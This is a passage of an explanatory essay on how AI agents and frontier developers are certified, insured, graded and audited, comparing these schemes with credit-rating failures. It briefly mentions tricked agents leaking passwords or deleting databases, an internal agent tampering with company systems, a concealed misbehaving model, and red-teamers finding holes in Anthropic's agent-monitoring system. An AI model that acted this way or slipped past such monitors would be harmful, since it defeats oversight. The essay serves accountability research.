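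AIUC's consortium of security executives, which advises on the standard, grew from more than 60 members in early February, according to Schellman (2026), to more than 250 by KPMG's announcement. These numbers are weak evidence of demand, because an executive can join without having their company require the certificate from vendors. Some vendors have used the tests to win customers, which is better evidence. Kvist told VentureBeat, in *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, that independent tests helped Ada, a customer-service company, close a deal with one of the five largest social media companies.

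AIUC has also taken the standard into software development by working with Cognition, which makes a coding agent. Mindgard points out that agents that run code are vulnerable to quite different attacks than agents that talk to callers. A tricked voice agent may promise a refund, while a tricked coding agent may publish a password or delete a database. The number of tests that targeted each tool a particular agent can use is therefore more informative than a total of 5,000 tests.

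In October 2026 AIUC gained a more established partner, the AICPA, which is the accountants' body behind SOC 2. Bramwell reports that the two organisations describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A payroll vendor could use it to answer questions about both its databases and its AI assistant, and accounting firms that already sell SOC 2 reports would have an obvious second product to sell.

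The AICPA's support may well do more for AIUC-1's reputation than any test result. It also brings in accountants, who have independence rules and a system for reviewing members' work, although SOC 2 has the same safeguards and has still had trouble with bulk reports. The independence rules bind the accountants, but Sensiba wrote in November that AIUC itself still conducts the technical evaluations.

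### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A stricter standard means fewer certificates to sell, and AIUC can lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer when an agent fails a test.

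AIUC-1 differs from older schemes in who accredits its auditors. A company that wants to certify others against ISO/IEC 42001 can apply to a national accreditation body, which doesn't sell the certificates. For AIUC-1, AIUC itself accredited Sensiba after watching it audit Cresta. Watching an auditor at work is a sensible check, and national bodies do it too. But an auditor who thought AIUC's own tests were too easy would have to tell AIUC, which also decides whether the auditor stays accredited.

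Another conflict comes from the help AIUC gives vendors. Dattani says one of its smallest customers, with two or three employees, needed hands-on help to implement the required safeguards and fix problems found in testing. The help probably made the product safer, but it also meant AIUC judged safeguards it had helped build, which auditors normally avoid.

Vendors also have a good deal of control because they choose both the auditor and the scope, as with SOC 2. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to submit, and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to check exactly which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. Kvist says AIUC is experimenting with certificates for an agent as set up for one particular customer, which could help.

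Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. He and Mindgard still regard an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls.

### How much AIUC stands to lose

AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest. Kvist contrasts AIUC with Moody's, which lost its customers' trust when its ratings failed in 2008 but didn't have to pay for the customers' losses. He says AIUC would have "skin in the game".

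Dattani says AIUC will be a *managing general agent*, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers, who put up the money to pay claims. The insurers will pay AIUC according to the profit they make on the policies. If claims are high, AIUC will earn much less or nothing, but the insurers will bear the losses. Mindgard says Beazley, a large London insurer, has been named as one of the partners.

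AIUC hasn't published its commission, but an example with invented figures shows how much this arrangement matters. Suppose a vendor with a weak agent pays AIUC $100,000 for a certificate and an insurer $30,000 for $5 million of cover. AIUC gets a fifth of the premium, $6,000, and loses it if there is a claim. If the agent has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss that year, the insurer should expect to lose

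2% × $5,000,000 = $100,000

which is more than three times the premium. AIUC should expect to lose 2% of $6,000, or $120. Even if one claim wiped out its commission on 50 such policies, the expected cost would be only $6,000, compared with a certification fee of $100,000.

With figures like these, the commission would do little to stop AIUC from passing a weak agent. Kvist next mentions a bigger threat, which is that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and it would go out of business. But that is a loss of trust, the penalty he thought too weak for Moody's. AIUC's position is still better in one way, because an insurer sees every claim and can quickly drop a partner whose certified agents keep failing, whereas thousands of separate investors relied on Moody's. So the founders' argument is reasonable if the insurers examine AIUC's work closely, but outsiders can't yet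 tell whether they do.

Some failures wouldn't cost AIUC or the insurers anything directly. A vendor can get a certificate without buying a policy, in which case there is no insured loss. Policies also have limits. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that, at its launch, AIUC said its policies covered up to $50 million. The insurers would pay at most that amount whether an agent did $500 million of damage or $5 billion. AIUC couldn't cover the rest, because it had raised a total of about €47 million by September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, roughly enough for one claim at the limit.

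The founders accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest AI risks. Kvist points to American nuclear power, where the law requires plant operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. He hopes insurers will start by covering losses of a few million dollars and cover larger ones as they gain confidence. For now, the incentive is strongest for ordinary mistakes such as false refunds and leaked records.

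### Certificates that examine something else

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, instead covers an organisation's management system, including its AI policies, its way of assessing risks and the people responsible for them. An auditor might ask who approved the refund agent, what risks they considered and whether anyone reviews complaints, but wouldn't try to trick the agent into paying out. A company could therefore hold the certificate and still sell an agent that is easy to fool, or build a robust agent without having an AI policy. Fieldguide has both certificates and a SOC 2 report, and Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates.

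BSI, the British standards organisation, was already certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001 when it added three schemes for AI products on October 14, 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes the new schemes.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Tests of the AI's behaviour | What the vendor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
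| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects | Attacks, repeated quarterly | A certificate and a chance to buy insurance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | None | A certificate |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished application, such as a chatbot | Accuracy, consistency, relevance and toxic language | A report on strengths and weaknesses |
| BSI risk management assessment | How a developer controls the risks of one product | Not the main purpose | A certificate, a report and a BSI mark |
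| BSI biometric assessment | High-risk systems such as remote face recognition | A review of the model and data where relevant | Preparation for approval under EU law |

The biometric scheme is a pilot. BSI can't grant formal EU approval until the authorities designate it, and the EU has postponed the requirement to December 2027. TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, which descend from the German boiler associations, also sell AI assessments.

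BSI's performance assessment is the closest to AIUC-1, but the two could easily reach different conclusions. A chatbot that answered ordinary questions accurately would do well in BSI's assessment even if a hostile user could make it reveal private data. BSI also both helps write standards and sells certification against them. It doesn't offer insurance with these schemes, so it lacks AIUC's extra conflict of interest, but also AIUC's financial stake in what happens after certification.

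### AI exclusions in ordinary insurance

Most companies already have liability and cyber insurance, so they might not need a separate policy for AI. But older policies often don't mention AI, and Kvist said in 2025 that this left it unclear whether they covered losses caused by AI. Dattani compares the situation to the early 2000s, when insurers and their customers spent years in court over whether ordinary policies covered computer failures.

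Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them. AgentInsured, a website that covers this market, says in its *AI liability insurance market map 2026* that half of the market is filing exclusions while the other half builds specialist cover. That division seems too neat, and it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

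Exclusions help companies like AIUC, because a vendor whose ordinary policy no longer covers its agent has more reason to buy a specialised one. Of the several available, Armilla's offers $25 million or more of cover per organisation and Testudo's up to $9.25 million, according to AgentInsured's *Lloyd's London market AI insurance capacity 2026*. AgentInsured puts the lowest price for $5 million of cover for a mid-sized company at $15,000 to $45,000 a year. At those prices, an insurer would lose money if more than 0.3% to 0.9% of its customers had a full $5 million loss each year, even before expenses and smaller claims. Insurers evidently either expect such losses to be rare or have excluded many of them from cover.

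Competition will also show how much inspection insurers want. Klaimee, another start-up, promises to certify and insure an agent in under 24 hours, after a scan of public data, 30 questions about governance and just over 100 attacks. If insurers accept that, AIUC will find it hard to sell thousands of tests. If Klaimee's customers have more claims, then under the boiler model its insurers should demand more testing or higher premiums.

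### Do certified agents fail less often?

There is no public data on whether certified agents fail less often in use than other agents. The closest evidence is Kvist's figure of a 90% fall in successful attacks during certification, which comes from the seller and describes AIUC's own tests. Encouragingly, it suggests that vendors fix problems in order to pass, but it doesn't show how many of those problems customers would have encountered.

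Testing whether certification reduces losses would require thousands of agents. If 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones caused a serious loss each year, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As with Cyber Essentials, they would also have to rule out that certified agents had fewer losses only because careful vendors were more likely to apply.

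Insurers will probably be the first to learn whether certified agents are safer than uncertified ones, because they will see claims from both groups. If insurers that cover both still charge much less for the same cover on certified agents after several years of claims, that would be fairly good evidence that the certificate identifies safer agents. AIUC has said since 2025 that safer agents will get better terms, but it has not published the size of any discount.

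## Grades and audits for the companies that build the most capable models

Insurers may eventually learn from claims whether certified agents make fewer costly mistakes. They will learn much less from claims about a *frontier developer*, a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability, because the harms people fear most from such companies are rare or have never happened. Outsiders therefore judge a frontier developer by how it tests its models, who can stop a release, and what it has promised to do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

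Some assessors grade a company using only what it has published, whether or not it wants a grade. Others work inside the company, where they can see unreleased models and internal documents, but usually on terms the company has agreed to. Grading from public information is cheap and can cover a dozen companies at once. Inside audits cover far fewer, but they let assessors check whether what a company has published about itself is true.

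### The AI Safety Index

The best-known public grades come from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence, such as research papers and benchmark results, and sent the companies a questionnaire about matters they seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections.

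Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each domain. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. The table shows the overall results and those for three of the six domains, from the Future of Life Institute's scorecard.

| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
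|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The top three companies all got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. An overall C+ doesn't show this difference, and a company could raise its overall grade just by publishing more.

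Small differences in the index don't mean much. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the December 2025 edition to a C, missing the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02 points. If the six domains count equally, one of the seven reviewers could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by grading it one full letter higher in a single domain, which would have added 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.024 points. A change that small would not close the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

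Some of the reviewers are well known for their worries about AI. One of them, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The panel may therefore grade more harshly than other experts would, though this should affect the grades overall more than the companies' ranking.

### SaferAI and the twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, gives narrower ratings, based on companies' *safety frameworks*. Many frontier developers publish one of these documents, which set out the catastrophic risks the company will watch for and what it will do about them. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes SaferAI's ratings of July 2025, which used 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention it, and 100% if its measures were exemplary. Google DeepMind had scored twice as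 high as Meta in October 2024, but Meta had now overtaken it. DeepMind responded that the report didn't take all of its safety efforts into account.

That December, SaferAI's researchers published a larger study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave some more weight than others. With each of the 780 scores, they published the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the exact passage it disagrees about, which it can't do with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

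The overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, if there were only two criteria, and one company scored 80% and 0% while another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%. The peer ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%, three times the median.

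| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (what the company does about risks) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (which risks it looks for) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (how much risk is too much) | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is a useful answer to companies that call stronger commitments impractical, since a competitor has already made each of them. It is probably a little too high, though, because scoring involves judgment and the highest of twelve scores is often one that the scorers set generously. If twelve frameworks all deserved 30% on some criterion, and the scorers were equally likely to give each of them 20% or 40%, the highest score would almost certainly be 40%.

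Copying could improve governance more than any other area. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company could adopt both without new science. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, where even the imaginary company scores only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and often used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure it. Some of this vagueness may be honest, since nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well.

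Other vagueness seems more deliberate. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, but it's unclear who makes the final decision. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have released. If every company did this, standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

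### What a public grade can establish

Public grades are good evidence of what a company discloses and promises, and repeated grading can also show when a company weakens its promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that some revised frameworks were weaker, without a clear justification.

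A public grade is much weaker evidence of what a company does. Suppose two developers promise to test every new model for a month before release, and one of them gives up after a week. Both would get the same mark for the promise unless someone leaked the truth. A developer that tested for two months but published nothing would get a lower mark than either. DeepMind's complaint about SaferAI is a version of this point and is fair, although outsiders can hardly credit a company for work they can't see.

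The Future of Life Institute's index covers somewhat more than companies' promises, because it includes benchmark results and real harms. But those results have the limits of any safety test, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The index also uses evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so it doesn't cover the access that Anthropic gave outside assessors that autumn.

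### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out what an inside audit should involve. The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that sell or perform assessments, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and the company behind AIUC-1. Two of SaferAI's raters are also authors. These people know the work well, but many of their employers would gain from wider demand for audits.

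Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They want the audit to cover the whole company, not just the products it sells, because a model can do harm without being released. For example, an AI agent used only for a developer's own research might tamper with the company's systems. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

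Since audits vary widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors would get more access at higher levels, which could include models' inner workings, training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

AAL-1 matches the best practice at the time of the paper. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of how the company manages risk. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would make progressively fewer assumptions and examine all systems, processes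 and risks. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trials to make them so.

A developer could give an auditor a well-behaved model to test while its own staff use a more powerful one that behaves badly. An AAL-1 auditor could test the first model thoroughly and never learn of the second. An AAL-2 auditor who interviewed staff and read training records would have a decent chance of finding it, unless the company had set out to hide it. To be sure no such model existed, an auditor might have to account for all the computing power the company had used, without relying on the company's own figures. So even a good audit today depends on the developer not lying on a large scale.

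Auditors also need specific commitments to audit against. If a company promises in its framework to pause "as appropriate", an auditor with access to every document might still be unable to tell whether the company had kept its word. The weaknesses SaferAI found in the frameworks therefore limit inside audits as well as public grades.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. For example, an auditor might write that a conclusion holds only while the developer keeps a certain monitoring system running. If the developer switched it off, the conclusion would lapse that day rather than at the end of the year.

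### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to this in practice is an arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, which gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

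Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share the designs when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. Leaks are a reasonable worry because an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive.

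Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of assessors, with METR alone at the top. Assessors in the middle tier get less access than METR but can also publish without permission. In the bottom tier, organisations such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader told only that outsiders have assessed Anthropic can't tell which arrangement applied.

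OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The value of its assessors' reports will depend on the same terms, above all who can redact the reports and who decides whether to publish them.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Another is the team's size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

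A few people with good access can still find things that no public grader could. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks. Both exercises were narrower than an audit of a whole company, but they tested whether a safeguard worked, which a grader can't do by reading a framework.

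### A verdict with its reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an assessor can convey more in prose than in a grade. METR published four in 2026, including one on October 20 about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. The May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR confidential material to help assess it, and METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim.

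That verdict is about Anthropic's argument. An assessor can reject the argument without believing that the models are dangerous, because a claim can be true even when the evidence for it is weak. It is hard to choose a grade for such a case, since a low one would suggest that the models were dangerous and a high one would hide the weak evidence.

Separate grades for risk and evidence would be better, but they would still leave out the assessor's reasons, which readers need to judge how long a verdict is likely to last. An assessor could give the same low-risk grade to models that are safe only because they can't do much harm and to models that are safe because the developer has reliably trained them to behave well. The developer's next, more capable model would need a new assessment in the first case, but in the second there is more reason to expect it to behave well too.

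The next model may not be far away. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR report from November on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

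The same commentary shows how much the control of redactions matters. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR had been able to say in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Both statements are useful because they show readers how much of the argument they can't see. But after the November report, readers have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic.

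Readers may also wonder whether a company persuaded its assessor to soften a draft. In May, METR addressed this by publishing both its original review and a version that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, with the differences listed in an appendix. The updated version still contained the unfavourable verdict.

Few people will read reasoned reviews. A purchasing manager can compare nine letter grades in a minute, but would need hours to compare nine reviews and might not understand them. METR has also reviewed only a few companies in this depth, so a buyer who wanted to compare Anthropic with Mistral would have to rely on the public grades.

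### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to outside assessment. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of "controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended. An independent board committee is to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

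Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord covers five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, including xAI, which got an F. It doesn't cover Mistral or the three Chinese developers.

The wording leaves companies a lot of room. An auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" is doing roughly what a SOC 2 auditor does, and a company with weak controls can pass if they work as designed. Under the four layers, the auditor's report goes to the board, but the company doesn't have to publish it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so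 the firms being audited will also help decide what counts as good practice.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticises the accord in a Fortune opinion piece, *Schellman CEO* (2026), for not specifying who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team like METR's months of access and the right to publish, while the other might hire a firm for two weeks to review controls it had helped design.

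Schellman sells AI assessments, as the article discloses, and Desai's proposed remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would favour established audit firms like it. Desai also praises the joint certificate from the AICPA and AIUC, and Schellman already audits companies against AIUC-1. The criticism is still correct, as the accord's text confirms. But if the remedies were too narrow, they could shut out some of the best assessors. METR's staff are researchers, not accountants, and an accountant without their technical skills would probably not have found the weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring. Desai accepts that assessments need both kinds of expertise.

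## Who pays the assessor, and when its verdict can be trusted

The White House accord doesn't specify who should pay the outside auditors. In most existing schemes, the company under assessment pays the assessor and usually chooses it too, as when a vendor hires a SOC 2 auditor or a borrower hires Moody's. Even an assessor that takes no fee can depend on the company for access. METR could do very little at Anthropic if Anthropic withdrew its access.

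An assessor in this position has an obvious reason to be lenient. Rating agencies usually reply that leniency would ruin them, because nobody wants the opinion of an agency known to sell good grades. This argument is serious but holds only under certain conditions.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor has to decide whether to pass a product that ought to fail. If it cares only about money, it will stay honest when

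*G* < *q* × *L*

where *G* is its gain from the false pass, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes it, and *L* is the future profit it would then lose. Say the assessor would keep a $50,000 fee by passing the product, and would lose $5 million of later profit if the truth came out. Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above 1%.

That is easy to achieve for products that fail often. But suppose a weak product has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident while its certificate is valid, and investigators would trace one in four such accidents to a careless assessment. The assessor then has only a 0.5% chance of being exposed, so it does better by lying.

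Other changes raise the chance of exposure that honesty requires.

| Situation | Gain from a false pass | Future profit lost | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Exposure comes five years later | $50,000 | $2.5 million | 2% |
| Four in five customers need only the document | $50,000 | $1 million | 5% |
| The client submits ten products | $500,000 | $5 million | 10% |
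| All three together | $500,000 | $0.5 million | About 100% |

A delay matters because money five years away is worth about half as much to an assessor that discounts the future at 15% a year. Customers who need a report only to satisfy a contract may stay after a scandal, as long as other companies still accept the report. And a client with ten products can take ten fees elsewhere. When all three conditions hold, the assessor would gain nothing from honesty, even if its dishonesty were sure to be discovered.

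*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency that can build a reputation and later exploit it. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough, because it can then profit most from inflating them and has little more trust to gain. A long record of accurate verdicts is therefore less reassuring than it seems, at least when the assessor's business has recently changed.

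*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) focuses more on the people who use the ratings. In its model, some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. A pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on returns may be one of the trusting investors. Agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose bad ratings. A more precise rating method doesn't necessarily help, because although it makes the agency more likely to get caught, it also makes a good rating more valuable, which increases the profit from a false one.

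Bolton and colleagues also predict that agencies will favour clients who bring them a lot of business. In a sample of deals backed by risky mortgages, the SEC found that 12 banks and other firms had arranged 80%. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, so an assessor that specialised in frontier developers would depend heavily on each client's fees.

On this reasoning, a large accounting firm with thousands of other clients should be a more honest AI assessor than a start-up. That may well be true, but the people who decide the verdict can have different incentives from their firm. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, which was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but Enron was one of the biggest clients of Andersen's Houston office. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, so the firm had far more to lose than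 the fees were worth.

Concern for reputation can also make verdicts worse. An assessor that reports a hidden flaw in a widely admired product takes a risk, because most people will assume the assessor is mistaken unless something later goes wrong with the product, so it may be safer to repeat what everyone already believes.

### Shopping for a verdict

A company can get a misleading verdict even if every assessor is honest, by approaching several and using only the most favourable verdict. This practice is called *ratings shopping*.

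Suppose an AI system deserves a score of 60 and the pass mark is 65. Each assessor is honest but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of scores fall between 50 and 70. One assessor will pass the system 31% of the time. If the vendor hires three independent assessors and publishes only the best score, it will have a pass 67% of the time:

1 − 0.69³ = 0.67

The highest of the three scores will average about 68. If the vendor had to publish all three scores and customers took the average, the system would pass only 19% of the time. The assessments would be much more informative, even if the assessors were no more honest or skilled.

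Shopping helps products near the pass mark most. A poor system that deserves 45 would still fail about 93% of the time with three attempts. Shopping also helps less when assessors are more accurate. If their errors were half as large, the system that deserves 60 would pass 16% of the time with one assessor and 40% with three. But tests of AI agents' safety often rank the same models quite differently, so a vendor could probably find a favourable verdict easily.

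Before 2008, issuers, the companies and banks that sell bonds, could easily shop for favorable ratings. An issuer typically paid an agency only if it asked the agency to publish the rating, so it could decline a proposed rating it disliked and go to a competitor. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, who admitted in 2008 that there was "a lot of rating shopping".

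They conclude that one agency can serve investors better than two. Suppose half of all investments are good, and each agency independently judges correctly 80% of the time. With one agency, 80% of the investments rated good are good. With two, issuers can publish only the favourable rating. A good investment then gets at least one good rating 96% of the time, and a bad investment does 36% of the time, so only 73% of the investments with a published good rating are good.

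An investor who noticed that the second rating was missing could judge the investment more accurately. If both agencies rated an investment as good, it would be good 94% of the time, but if only one did, the chance would be 50%. The missing rating harms investors who don't ask what happened to it. Similarly, an AI vendor may have failed another assessment before getting its certificate, and customers usually have no way to find out.

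In 2008, New York's attorney general and the three large rating agencies agreed on a partial remedy, under which issuers would pay an agency in advance, whatever rating it proposed. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate its ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping for the best rating. The researchers therefore also want agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer requests. They warn that an agency that has already been paid may put less effort into accuracy, which could make some oversight of its methods necessary.

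### The triple-A failures

Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, divided into layers called tranches. If borrowers stopped paying, the bottom tranche lost money first, and the top one lost money only after those below it were wiped out. A bank could therefore get a triple-A rating for most of a pool of risky loans if an agency agreed that the lower tranches were large enough to absorb the losses.

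The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. The agency eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The work had been very profitable, and Bolton and colleagues note that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006.

These figures show that the ratings were badly wrong, but not why. S&P's president told Congress that the firm's historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated what happened. Honest analysts who had never seen house prices fall nationwide could have made the same mistake.

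Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for evidence that honest modelling errors wouldn't explain. They examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pooled bonds and other debts, often including the riskier tranches of mortgage securities. For each, they compared the share that a leading agency rated triple-A with the share that the agency's own model supported. The difference was the adjustment, so if the model supported 65% and the agency allowed 75%, the adjustment was 10 percentage points.

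The agency often made adjustments in the issuer's favour, and they tended to be larger when the model supported only a small triple-A share. If the agency's analysts had known something that the model missed, the CDOs with large adjustments should have done about as well as the others. Instead, they later suffered more severe downgrades. This is hard to explain as an innocent error in the model, although it doesn't prove that the analysts were motivated by fees.

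Other studies fit the reputation argument fairly well. Bolton and colleagues cite findings that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom and that agencies rated large issuers of complex products more favourably.

The failure was also less uniform than the downgrades suggest. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that privately issued securities backed directly by home loans and initially rated triple-A had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. That is a lot for debt that was supposed to be almost riskless, but far less than an 83% downgrade rate might imply. A downgrade means that an agency now considers a security riskier, and many downgraded securities still repaid most of what they owed. CDOs, which were a further step removed from the loans, generally did much worse.

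### What changes when the issuer pays

The rating agencies' switch to charging issuers provides a more direct test. Moody's made the switch in 1970, but S&P charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. So for a few years, an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated the same bonds.

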